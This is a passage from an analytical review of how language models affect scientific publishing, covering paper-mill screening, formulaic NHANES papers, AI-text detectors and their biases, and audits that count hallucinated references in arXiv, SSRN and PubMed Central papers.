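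The growth of paper mills since then is hard to measure. *Decontamination of the scientific literature* (2022) reports 1,823 papers with tortured phrases as of October 2021. By early 2025 the same screening project had flagged more than 18,000 papers with at least five such phrases each, according to *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025). But the researchers kept adding phrases to their list, and newly added phrases can also appear in old papers, so the number of such papers published each year may not have grown tenfold.

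In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) applied one classifier to 2.6 million cancer papers from 1999 to 2024. They trained it on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted paper-mill papers, because mills often fill in templates of ready-made sentences. The classifier flagged 9.87% of the cancer papers, and flagged papers became much more common over the period.

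The rise in the share of papers flagged is more informative than the 9.87% figure itself. If the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of genuine papers, those errors would make up about half of the flags. Most of the genuine papers used to train it came from leading journals, Taiwan or the Nordic countries, so it may also have learned differences in style unrelated to fraud.

Retractions can also distort comparisons over time. Scancar and colleagues mention that the publisher Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 suspected paper-mill papers from its Hindawi journals over two years. Journals usually take years to retract a paper, so an auditor who leaves out retracted papers removes more bad work from the older years than from the latest one, which makes the latest year look worse.

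### Formulaic papers from public health data

The best-documented recent surge in papers involves NHANES, a US health survey whose data anyone can download. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) searched for papers that used NHANES to link a single factor, such as vitamin D, to a single condition, such as depression. They found about 4 a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

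ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, so it could have contributed to almost none of the 33 papers from that year. Suchak and colleagues' totals imply that there were 11 papers in 2021, so the number tripled in 2022, grew 2.5-fold in 2023 and was on course to triple again in 2024. Growth was about as fast before ChatGPT as after it, though it might have slowed without chatbots.

Suchak and colleagues point to other possible causes, including free software packages that download and analyse the data automatically. Only 2 of the 25 papers from 2014 to 2020 had a primary author based in China, compared with 292 of the 316 from 2021 to 2024. Suchak and colleagues suspect that paper mills and generative AI played a part, but they did not measure AI use or attribute any individual paper to a mill.

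*Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025) identifies NHANES papers that tested the same link in the same population as another paper: 3 from 2021, 12 from 2022 and 198 from 2024. The total number of NHANES papers only doubled between 2022 and 2024. If researchers had been choosing topics independently, that doubling would have increased accidental duplicates about fourfold at most, but they increased more than sixteenfold.

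Maupin and colleagues also had language models rewrite published papers as three "new" ones, which took about two hours each. A leading plagiarism checker found no more than 5% overlap between any of the three and a single source, too little to raise a warning. Language models can therefore produce such duplicates quickly, but the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell from their counts how people produced the published ones.

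These studies show that the mix of papers can change quickly, but none of them counted ghost references. Estimating how such a change affects an audit would also require the error rate in formulaic papers.

### Output after authors start using AI

AI could also change the mix by helping some authors write more than others. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints posted to arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN between January 2018 and June 2024. They ran a detector of AI-written text on the abstracts and treated an author's first flagged paper after ChatGPT's release as the start of AI use. They then compared each such author's output before and after that date with that of similar authors who had no flagged papers.

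Output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. On arXiv, it rose by 43.0% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions and by 23.7% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Kusumegi and colleagues expect a growing share of papers to come from countries where English is not the main language. This would change the average error rate only if authors in those countries made more or fewer errors than others.

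Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, object to how the study dates AI use. The more papers an author posts in a month, the more likely the detector is to flag at least one. The month before the first flag has no flagged papers by definition, so it tends to be a quiet month, and the study measures later output against it. Suppose that the detector flags papers at random with probability *p* and that an author's monthly output follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts. Average output in the quiet month is then 1 − *p* times the normal level, and simply returning to normal looks like an increase by a factor of

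1/(1 − *p*)

The detector flagged 14.7% of papers, which would produce a spurious rise of about 17%. Renault and colleagues also replaced the detector with a search for the words "data", "paper" or "find", and the apparent rise was about 45%. It was 43% when they repeated the original analysis with an AI detector.

Flagging papers by common words catches far more papers than the detector does, which makes the spurious rise larger. In their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead flagged papers at random at the detector's rate. Output after the first real flag was still about 13% higher than after the first random one, or 20% higher with a stricter detector setting. For authors with flagged papers in 2023, they also compared output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022. It rose by 17.3%, while the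 same test on data from before ChatGPT showed almost no change. This comparison had no control group, so a general increase in submissions could account for part of the rise.

Authors who use AI therefore probably publish more afterwards, though the gain is smaller than first reported. AI may not be the cause, since people who are about to write more papers may also be more likely to try a chatbot. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports more signs of AI use in papers whose first authors post preprints often. Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim to have shown causation in either paper.

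Gains of this size would have a modest effect on the average error rate. In the example at the start of this section, if AI doubled only the careless authors' output, the average would rise from 0.19% to 0.26%, far less than the tenfold increase that Topaz and colleagues found in the share of biomedical papers with a fabricated reference. A larger composition effect would require many new authors or a much bigger increase in paper-mill output.

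According to AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), the 2025 study cannot show whether authors who use AI make more citation errors, because the team examined only citations that they could confirm as real. The study found that these authors cite more books and slightly newer works, which are more likely to go unmatched even though they are real.

### When AI changes the mix

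If chatbots let careless authors triple their output, AI makes the literature less reliable even though each author is as careful as before.

The *total effect* of AI is the gap between the actual and counterfactual error rates, including any part caused by changes in who publishes. The *direct effect* is the change in a given author's error rate. Suppose AI triples the careless authors' output and makes both groups more error-prone.

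| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Careful authors | 900 papers, 0.10% wrong | 900 papers, 0.15% wrong |
| Careless authors | 100 papers, 1.0% wrong | 300 papers, 1.2% wrong |
| Average error rate | 0.19% | 0.41% |

The total effect is 0.22 percentage points. To estimate the average direct effect, an auditor can apply the new error rates to the old mix of papers, which gives an average of 0.255%, or 0.065 points more than without AI. The remaining 0.16 points come from the extra papers by careless authors. (Using the new mix instead would give a direct effect of 0.09 points, so the auditor should state which mix the estimate uses.)

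A librarian who wants to know how much AI has damaged the literature needs the total effect. The auditor should then adjust for only those changes in the mix that AI did not cause, such as a database's decision to add journals. In this example, adjusting for the whole change would hide about 70% of the damage. A university deciding whether to let its researchers use chatbots needs the direct effect, so the auditor should adjust for author mix. If the university relied on the 0.22 points, it would overestimate the average harm more than threefold.

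A change in the mix of papers can have several causes. Formulaic NHANES papers were multiplying before ChatGPT, and chatbots may have helped to sustain the growth. If an auditor adjusts for all of these papers, the estimate will leave out AI's contribution to their growth. If the auditor makes no adjustment, the estimate will count growth that was already under way as an effect of AI. If AI and the other causes both made such papers more common, and nothing else affected the error rate, AI's total effect on the error rate lies between the two estimates.

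Bekkerman and colleagues suggest that biomedical researchers' reference lists may have grown longer because researchers use chatbots to search the literature. If so, AI caused some of the increase in errors per paper, and measuring errors per reference leaves that part out.

An auditor can estimate the direct effect by following the same authors over time, which keeps the mix of authors fixed. But this leaves out people who first published after ChatGPT's release, and Zhao and colleagues found that authors with unmatched references had published relatively little before 2023. An estimate of the total effect has to include these newcomers. Reporting the number of papers and the error rate separately for new and established authors would show how much of a rise comes from each group.

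## Detectors of AI-written text as a measure of AI use

An auditor who wants to know whether AI caused a rise in errors also has to measure *exposure*, which is whether, or how much, a record's authors used AI. The auditor can then check whether errors rose most where AI use rose most. Many authors do not disclose their AI use, so auditors usually estimate it from the style of the text.

AI-styled prose does not show that a paper's references came from AI. One author might collect references by hand and ask a chatbot to correct the English, while another writes every sentence and pastes in references from a chatbot. A text detector would tend to flag the first paper and pass the second. Using AI for language editing is common. Almost all astronomers who declare AI use in their papers give grammar, clarity or language editing as the purpose, according to *More than half of recent astronomy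 papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026).

AI-styled prose does not show that a paper contains errors either. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) estimates that 89% of biomedical papers from December 2025 had some AI help with the writing. Topaz and colleagues found a fabricated reference in one in 277 biomedical papers. Even if AI had helped write all of those with a fabricated reference, only about one in 250 AI-assisted papers would have contained one.

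### Classifying single documents

A classifier scores one text at a time and flags it as AI-written if the score passes a threshold. Pangram and GPTZero are two widely used commercial classifiers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes Pangram as a neural network trained to tell human from AI text, with extra training on human texts that are easy to mistake for AI. GPTZero relies on perplexity, which measures how improbable the word choices are under a language model, and on burstiness, which measures how much perplexity varies within a text. Both tools can also label a text as mixed.

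Zhao and colleagues ran the detector Pangram on 127,182 arXiv abstracts from 2020 to 2025. Pangram splits longer texts into overlapping windows and gives each window a score from 0 to 1, and the researchers averaged these scores for each abstract. To compare subfields, they averaged the abstract scores within each subfield and subtracted that subfield's average from before ChatGPT.

### The mixture model

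Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimate the share of AI text in a whole collection without classifying any single document. They treat the collection as a mixture

(1 − *a*)*P* + *aQ*

where *P* describes how often people use certain words, *Q* describes how often a language model uses them, and *a* is the share of AI text.

They applied the model to peer reviews for AI conferences. To estimate *P*, they counted how often each adjective appeared in the sentences of reviews from before ChatGPT. To estimate *Q*, they gave a language model the papers and the reviewers' instructions, had it write reviews, and counted the adjectives in those. The counts give the probability of any sentence *x* under *P* and under *Q*. They then chose the value of *a* that makes the new reviews most probable, which is the value that maximises

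*L*(*a*) = Σ log[(1 − *a*)*P*(*x*) + *aQ*(*x*)]

where the sum runs over all sentences in the new reviews.

Suppose the model used only one adjective, "meticulous", which appears in 1% of human sentences, 11% of AI sentences and 3% of the sentences in a new collection. Then *a* = (3 − 1)/(11 − 1) = 20%. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction again, with the human rate as the false-positive rate and the AI rate as the sensitivity. The full model combines the evidence from many adjectives.

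The researchers estimated that a language model had written or substantially changed 10.6% of the sentences in reviews for ICLR 2024. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to 1.1 million papers. By September 2024 the estimate for computer science abstracts had reached 22.5%, according to United Nations University's *The Silent Revolution*.

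Estimates of AI use depend on which model and instructions the researchers use to produce the AI text. Holzwarth and colleagues point to two studies of the same computer science abstracts from early 2024 that estimated AI use at 18% and 35%.

The method also works badly on single documents. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026) applied it to individual abstracts of Japanese research grants and classified 13.7% of those from fiscal year 2022 as AI-generated. Very few authors could have been using AI then, so that figure does not reflect real AI use. The share was still 14.5% in 2024 but rose to 37.3% in 2026, probably because more authors were using AI.

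### Excess vocabulary

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) used a method that doesn't require sample AI texts. They calculated how often each word appeared in PubMed abstracts in 2021 and 2022, extended the trend to 2024, and compared this forecast with the actual frequency. They found 379 style words that had become unexpectedly common. "Delves", for example, appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected.

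The word "potential" appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected, which suggests that at least 5.2% of abstracts had gone through a language model. Combining words raises this minimum to 13.6% with a set of 291 rare words and 13.4% with a separate set of 10 common words. Kobak and colleagues averaged the two and concluded that authors had used AI on at least 13.5% of abstracts from 2024.

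This is a minimum because some AI-edited abstracts contain none of the marker words, and others contain words that the author would have used anyway. Holzwarth and colleagues correct for this. Let *q* be the share of texts that contain a marker word, *p* the share expected without AI, and *m* the share among AI-assisted texts. Then

*a* = (*q* − *p*)/(*m* − *p*)

Nobody can directly observe *m*, the share of AI-assisted abstracts that contain a given word, but it cannot exceed 1. The share of abstracts written with AI, *a*, must therefore be at least (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*), where *q* is the observed share of abstracts containing the word and *p* is the share expected without AI. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with an expected 33%. The minimum is therefore 0.17/0.67, or 25%, instead of the 17% found by subtracting *p* from *q*. Holzwarth and colleagues then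 use larger sets of words, so that nearly every AI-assisted text should contain at least one and *m* is close to 1. They treat the resulting minimum as an estimate of actual use. In simulations, it came within two percentage points of the true value.

### How much AI use the methods find

Classifiers give much lower estimates of AI use than the vocabulary method. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran Pangram and GPTZero on abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. The table compares their results with the vocabulary estimates.

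| Source | Texts | Period | Share with signs of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobak and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | At least 13.5% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | 31% |
| | Biomedical papers, main text | 2024 | 52% |
| | Biomedical abstracts | December 2025 | 68% |
| | Biomedical papers, main text | December 2025 | 89% |
| *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* | Astronomy papers | Early 2026 | 87% |
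| Karr and colleagues, Pangram | Abstracts in four fields | 2023–2025 | 15% |
| Karr and colleagues, GPTZero | The same abstracts | 2023–2025 | 9% |

These figures measure different things. The 89% includes any paper in which a model edited even one paragraph. Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI in 68% of 255-word passages from Discussion sections but only 32% of those from Methods sections. Classifiers are better at finding texts that a model mostly wrote.

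Estimates for a single year also vary widely. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) put the share of 2024 papers with signs of AI at around 10%, compared with the later figure of 52% for biomedical papers.

The astronomy estimate has a margin of error of 8 to 10 percentage points. It depends on papers whose authors declared AI use, and on the assumption that papers with undeclared AI use contain about as many marker words. If they contain only half as many, the estimate for 2025 rises by 22 points.

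### False positives on human writing

In 2023 researchers found that popular detectors flagged as AI-written more than half of a set of essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, reports that the TOEFL essays that every detector misclassified had unusually low perplexity. Language learners tend to choose common words, which a language model predicts most easily. The detectors flagged fewer essays after the researchers had ChatGPT make the vocabulary more like a native speaker's.

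Turnitin later reported that its detector treated native and non-native writers differently only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). This matters for audits that use abstracts, because the median biomedical abstract in the study by Holzwarth and colleagues had 255 words.

Leading commercial detectors now mistake far fewer human texts for AI writing. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested Pangram on 1,992 human texts from before 2020 and found a false-positive rate close to zero. Epoch AI ran Pangram and GPTZero on 495 human passages in 2026 and got no false positives from either, though a third detector, Originality.ai, flagged 19. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 200 human texts. A newer version of Pangram flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from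 the control period in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026).

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) provides the best recent check for bias against non-native writers. It examines essays from nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. Among essays from 2020 to 2022, GPTZero labelled 0.1% to 0.3% as AI-written with high confidence, and Pangram labelled at most 0.1%. The study found no higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. But applicants to a competitive programme probably write better English than the average TOEFL candidate, so the detectors could still be biased against weaker writers.

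Free detectors can still be very unreliable. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 of them on academic manuscripts by non-native writers, using each detector's standard settings. On manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%.

Park and colleagues also tested a version of each manuscript that a native speaker had edited without AI rewriting. Editing raised the false-positive rate of one detector, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25.2% to 31.6%, but lowered that of another, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%. An auditor using Fast-DetectGPT could therefore mistake growing use of human editors for growing use of AI.

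### Edited and mixed text

Despite these low false-positive rates, detectors can miss a lot of AI text. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram and GPTZero caught nearly everything that models wrote from a simple prompt, but each missed about a quarter of the passages in which models imitated a particular scientist's style.

AI rewriting of human text is harder to detect than text AI writes from scratch. Karr and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash write new abstracts from the text of published articles, and the detector Pangram missed about 3% of them, while GPTZero missed about 15%. When Gemini rewrote the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, Pangram missed 36% and GPTZero 62%. After they ran the AI texts through a "humanizer", a program designed to evade detection, both detectors missed more than 96%.

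A detector should flag an AI-rewritten abstract if the auditor counts any AI use as exposure, but not if the auditor counts only papers that a model drafted. *SnapJudge* (2026) describes a detector with a separate category for AI-polished text. In one test, the detector classified at most 3% of polished reviews as AI-generated. Other detectors make no such distinction. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) reports that light polishing of human-written articles reduced Originality.ai's accuracy from 92% to 12%. *MixDetect* (2026) points out that even detectors with a mixed category usually give one label or score for the whole text and do not measure how much AI contributed to each part.

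Two good detectors can also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 news articles, half of which Pangram had labelled as AI and half as human. GPTZero classified 108 of the 500 AI-labelled articles as human, but only 10 of the 500 human-labelled articles as AI or mixed. An auditor who switched from Pangram to GPTZero would therefore find less AI use in the same articles.

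### Calibrating on old text

As with reference checkers, auditors can calibrate a text detector on a placebo period. Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, show why they should do this separately for each field and country. They first applied the mixture model to papers from 2021 using one set of word frequencies for all of them. The estimated AI share was below 1% in mathematics and physics but 17% in economics and in the humanities. It averaged 9% for American papers and no more than about 1% for Russian ones. When they estimated separate word frequencies for each combination of field and country, the standard deviation of the 2021 estimates fell from 5.2 to 1.6 percentage points.

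Calibration assumes that human writing has not changed since the old texts were written. Isley and colleagues found signs of change even before ChatGPT. The share of essays that Pangram labelled as AI or mixed rose from 1.4% in 2020 to 2.8% in 2022. Applicants' style may have shifted, or some may have used earlier AI writing tools.

The assumption becomes less reliable each year. People who read a lot of AI prose may pick up its characteristic words, and Holzwarth and colleagues cite evidence that this is happening in speech. This habit makes AI use look more common than it is. Other writers now avoid words such as "delve" because readers associate them with chatbots, which makes AI use look less common.

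The formula for the vocabulary method shows how much such changes could matter. It can also be written as

*a* = 1 − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)

so an estimate of 89% means that papers without any marker word are only 11% as common as expected. Suppose that changes in human style alone would have made such papers a third rarer. The corrected estimate is then 1 − 0.11/0.67, or about 84%. The same change would lower the estimate for abstracts much more, from 68% to about 52%.

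Changes in human style could also explain some differences between fields. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged no abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but flagged 2% of chemistry abstracts and 27% of theology abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Pangram is somewhat better at recognising AI-rewritten abstracts in theology (92%) than in chemistry (74%), but that difference is far too small to explain the gap. Theologians may use AI more than chemists, or their own writing may have become more like the text Pangram flags. To find out, an auditor would need recent theology abstracts known to be free of AI.

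### What misclassified exposure does to an audit

If a detector makes mistakes at random, a real link between AI use and errors will look weaker than it is. Suppose authors used AI in half of 10,000 papers, and 2% of the AI-assisted papers contain a ghost reference, compared with 1% of the others. The detector flags 60% of the AI-assisted papers and 10% of the others, whether or not they contain a ghost reference.

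| | With a ghost reference | Without one | Share with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actual AI use** | | | |
| AI used | 100 | 4,900 | 2.0% |
| AI not used | 50 | 4,950 | 1.0% |
| **Detector's result** | | | |
| Flagged | 65 | 3,435 | 1.9% |
| Not flagged | 85 | 6,415 | 1.3% |

AI-assisted papers are twice as likely as other papers to contain a ghost reference, but flagged papers are only 1.4 times as likely as unflagged ones. This is mainly because the detector missed 2,000 AI-assisted papers, which raised the rate among unflagged papers.

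This gets worse as AI use becomes nearly universal. Suppose 89% of authors use AI and the detector still catches 60% of their papers, but now never flags a human-written paper. About three quarters of the unflagged papers are then AI-assisted, and the twofold difference shrinks to a ratio of 1.13. An auditor could easily miss a difference that small.

Zhao and colleagues compare whole subfields, relating AI-styled text to unmatched references. In such a comparison, if a detector catches half of all AI-assisted papers, two subfields with true AI use of 20% and 60% will appear to have 10% and 30%. The gap in AI use looks half as large as it is, so any gap in error rates looks twice as large per percentage point of AI use. The correlation stays the same if the detector works equally well in every subfield.

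A detector can also make AI use appear linked to unmatched references when it is not. Suppose nobody uses AI, but the detector flags 20% of economics papers and 2% of mathematics papers because of their style. Economists also cite more reports that databases do not cover, so 3% of their papers have an unmatched reference, compared with 1% in mathematics.

| | With an unmatched reference | Without one | Share with one |
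|---|---|---|---|
| **Economics** | | | |
| Flagged | 30 | 970 | 3.0% |
| Not flagged | 120 | 3,880 | 3.0% |
| **Mathematics** | | | |
| Flagged | 1 | 99 | 1.0% |
| Not flagged | 49 | 4,851 | 1.0% |
| **Both fields** | | | |
| Flagged | 31 | 1,069 | 2.8% |
| Not flagged | 169 | 8,731 | 1.9% |

Within each field, flagged and unflagged papers are equally likely to have an unmatched reference. When the auditor combines the fields, flagged papers appear almost 1.5 times as likely to have one, because most of them are in economics, where unmatched references are more common. Comparing papers only within the same field removes this false link.

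Language background can produce the same pattern. If a detector wrongly flags more papers by non-native writers, and those writers cite more works in other languages that databases fail to match, flagged papers will have more unmatched references even if nobody used AI. A perfect detector would not solve the problem, because non-native writers appear to use AI more. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 72% of 2025 papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers had AI help, compared with 37% from English-speaking countries. An auditor should compare papers from the same country and field, and check by hand whether the unmatched works in other languages exist.

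## Before-and-after audits of references

Auditors who cannot tell which authors used AI can still compare references from before and after language models became common. Several teams published such comparisons in 2026, and all found a rise in false references. The two largest audits both cover biomedical papers in PubMed Central, but the rate in one is more than 20 times as high as in the other.

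### Matching 111 million references

Zhao and colleagues checked papers from January 2020 to August 2025 in four collections. The last two columns of the table are estimates explained below.

| Collection | Papers | References | Excess unmatched rate, August 2025 | Hallucinated references, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
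| SSRN | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (10% sample) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

They discarded the 18.2% of references that had no title. Their software looked up each remaining title in a local index and retrieved the 20 most similar records. It accepted a record as a match in any of three cases:

- The two titles differed by at most three characters.
- The longer title began or ended with the shorter one, which had to contain at least 10 letters or digits.
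- The number of insertions and deletions needed to turn one title into the other was at most 10% of their combined length.

These rules matched 95.1% of the references. They are loose enough that a ghost reference called "Deep learning for tumour grading" could match a real paper called "Deep learning".

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then removed references to news articles, reports, theses and other sources that it classified as non-academic, which cut the unmatched share from 4.9% to 2.33%. Many of the remaining failures came from garbled titles, so the model extracted those titles again from the original text, and a second search lowered the share to 1.54%. The researchers then searched Google Scholar for the remaining references and counted as unmatched only those that this search also failed to find.

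### From unmatched references to an excess rate

To estimate how much the unmatched rate had risen, Zhao and colleagues fitted the regression

*U*ᵢⱼₜ = *α* + *ε*ₜ + *γ*ⱼ + *η*ᵢⱼₜ

where *U* is 1 if reference *i* is unmatched and 0 if it is matched, *t* is the month of the citing paper, and *j* is the journal or other venue that the reference names. The term *α* is a constant and *η* is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. The researchers set *ε* to zero for November 2022, the month that ended with ChatGPT's release. For any other month, *ε*ₜ is the difference in the unmatched rate from that month, and this is the excess rate in the table.

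The term *γ*ⱼ is a *fixed effect*, a separate constant for each venue. It keeps a change in what authors cite from looking like a rise in errors. Suppose 2% of references to working papers are unmatched, compared with 0.1% of references to journals. If working papers grow from 10% to 20% of all references, the overall unmatched rate rises from 0.29% to 0.48%. The regression would show no increase, because the unmatched rate for each kind of reference stayed the same.

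Venue fixed effects can also hide ghost references. If a model invents a journal that appears in only one reference, that journal's fixed effect absorbs the whole error, so the reference adds nothing to the estimate. In PubMed Central, the researchers also left out venues with fewer than 10 references before 2023, because many were non-English journals whose titles matched poorly. This removes most invented journals, along with real journals that are new.

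Attributing the excess to AI assumes that the unmatched rate for a given venue would otherwise have stayed at its November 2022 level. Suppose the rate would have risen after that by 0.05 percentage points a year without AI, for example because indexes were slow to add new works. By August 2025 this would have added about 0.14 points. That is two thirds of the excess in bioRxiv and half in PubMed Central, but only about a third in arXiv and 7% in SSRN.

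### Checking the excess by hand

A hand check makes a large drift of this kind unlikely. Eight students searched the web, without using language models, for 100 unmatched references from each collection, all from the third quarter of 2025. If the whole excess consists of ghost references and the baseline consists of real works that the software failed to find, the share of unmatched references that do not exist should be

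*p* = *ε* / (*ε* + *u*₀)

where *u*₀ is the baseline unmatched rate. With an excess of 0.39% and a baseline of, say, 0.3%, *p* would be 57%. If gaps in the indexes had caused the excess, the students would have found most of the works and the share would have been much lower. In all four collections, the predicted share fell within the 95% confidence interval around the share that the students found.

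Each interval extends roughly 10 percentage points either way, so some drift could have gone unnoticed. The students did not check references from before 2023, so they had no direct measure of how many ghost references people were already producing. The agreement between the students' share and the predicted share loosely limits that number, because older kinds of ghost reference would have raised the students' share above the predicted one. In the example with a 0.3% baseline, 10 points correspond to about 0.07% of all references.

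The rise in unmatched references is therefore mostly a rise in references to works that do not exist.

Zhao and colleagues also tried looser matching rules, and the rise remained in all four collections. SSRN had begun to take in many papers from outside the social sciences through partnerships with journals such as *The Lancet*, so they repeated the SSRN analysis with only social science papers and still found a rise.

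A few very bad papers don't account for the increase either. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references were unmatched grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched grew by 0.1 points. This is evidence against the explanation that a small number of wholly fabricated paper-mill manuscripts supply most of the ghost references, but mills could still be putting one or two into each paper.

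### The estimate of 146,932

Zhao and colleagues estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025 by multiplying each month's excess rate by the number of references that month. Their data ended in August, so they projected the rest of the year from an exponential curve fitted to the monthly counts. Four months at August's level would add about 51,000 references, so at least a third of the annual total probably comes from the projected months.

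PubMed Central accounts for 64% of the August count. Its 8,140 references correspond to about 3 million references checked in a month, but the 10% sample averages under 300,000, so the researchers must have scaled the sample up. An error of 0.05 percentage points in the PubMed Central rate would change that month's count by about 1,500, three times the estimate for bioRxiv.

SSRN has the highest rate but the sparsest data for August. Dividing 767 by 1.91% gives about 40,000 references, a tenth of SSRN's monthly average in the table. That is enough references to make chance error small, but the papers containing them may not be typical of SSRN.

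### Starting from identifiers

Topaz and colleagues audited 2,471,758 open-access papers that appeared in PubMed Central between 1 January 2023 and 18 February 2026. The papers contained 125.6 million references, and the team kept the 97.1 million (77%) that had a PMID, the number that identifies a PubMed record. Their software compared each reference with the record under its PMID. When the two disagreed, the software filtered out extraction errors, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, screened out harmless differences such as informally shortened titles.

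The software then searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The researchers classed a reference as fabricated if it appeared in none of them, and as an ordinary error if the work existed but the PMID was wrong. They counted 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026.

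Three reviewers examined 500 entries without knowing how the software had classified them. The researchers used their judgements to estimate the software's precision, or positive predictive value, at 91%, so about 364 of the 4,046 references were probably false positives. These cannot have produced the rise, but they may distort its size. If they were spread evenly over all the papers, they would amount to 1.5 per 10,000 papers in every period. Subtracting them would leave 2.5 per 10,000 in 2023 and 55.4 in early 2026, a 22-fold increase instead of a 14-fold one. The validation did not measure how many fabricated references the software missed.

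The series begins a month after ChatGPT's release, so it has no proper baseline from before language models, though its first months can partly serve as one. According to CIDRAP, the researchers assume that papers are published 100 to 200 days after submission. If so, a paper submitted on the day ChatGPT was released would have come out between March and June 2023, and almost everything published in January and February would have been written without it. Running the same software on papers from 2020 to 2022 would be an easy way to get a better baseline.

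The mix of article types explains little of the increase. Review articles were 57% more likely than other papers to contain a fabricated reference, so even a complete switch from other papers to reviews would raise the rate by only 57%. Paper mills, which Topaz and colleagues name as a possible contributor, are harder to rule out. The researchers describe 11 papers published in one surgical journal in 2025 that shared two core co-authors and contained 15 fabricated references on subjects from gene editing to gut bacteria. However, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. Topaz told Retraction Watch that many of these were probably honest mistakes by authors who had not checked a chatbot's output, though the audit did not test this.

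### Responses to the *Lancet* letter

Most of the published responses concern what journals should do. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argue in an accompanying commentary that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews, told Retraction Watch that the letter left out considerable detail about its methods. The research ethicist Mohammad Hosseini called the analysis "simplistic", partly because it gave a passing reference the same weight as one on which a paper's conclusions depend. (The same article misprints the total as 4,406, a reminder that people still swap digits.)

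A reader commenting under that article made the most useful criticism for interpreting the count. A work that does not exist has no PMID, so a ghost reference can enter this audit only if it carries the PMID of some other work. Few journals ask authors for PMIDs, so the reader suspects that software at the publisher or at PubMed Central attached most of them by matching the ghost to a real paper with similar details. If so, the audit counts only the ghosts that the software mislabelled, and a change in the software could change the count. Such a change alone seems unlikely to explain a twelvefold rise, but nobody has measured how often this mislabelling happens or whether it has become more common.

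### Why the two rates differ

Topaz and colleagues report fabricated references per paper, and Zhao and colleagues report an excess per reference. Comparing them requires dividing the per-paper rate by the average number of references per paper.

| | PMID references only | All references |
|---|---|---|
| References per paper | 39.3 | 50.8 |
| Topaz and colleagues, fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.013% | 0.010% |
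| Zhao and colleagues, PubMed Central, August 2025 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| Ratio | 21 | 27 |

The true gap is probably wider, because the lower rate comes from a later and worse period. The ratio for PMID references is about 34 when calculated with the average for all of 2025.

Both teams drew on open-access papers in PubMed Central, so a difference in populations cannot explain much of the gap between their rates. False positives in the *Lancet* audit cannot explain it either, since removing them would lower the smaller rate further. The restriction to references with PMIDs could explain nearly all of it. At a rate of 0.27%, 10,000 papers with 508,000 references would contain about 1,370 ghosts. Topaz and colleagues found 51 per 10,000 papers. The other 1,320 could all be among the 115,000 references without a PMID, which would make 1.1% of those references ghosts. That is believable, because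 a work that does not exist should not have a PMID.

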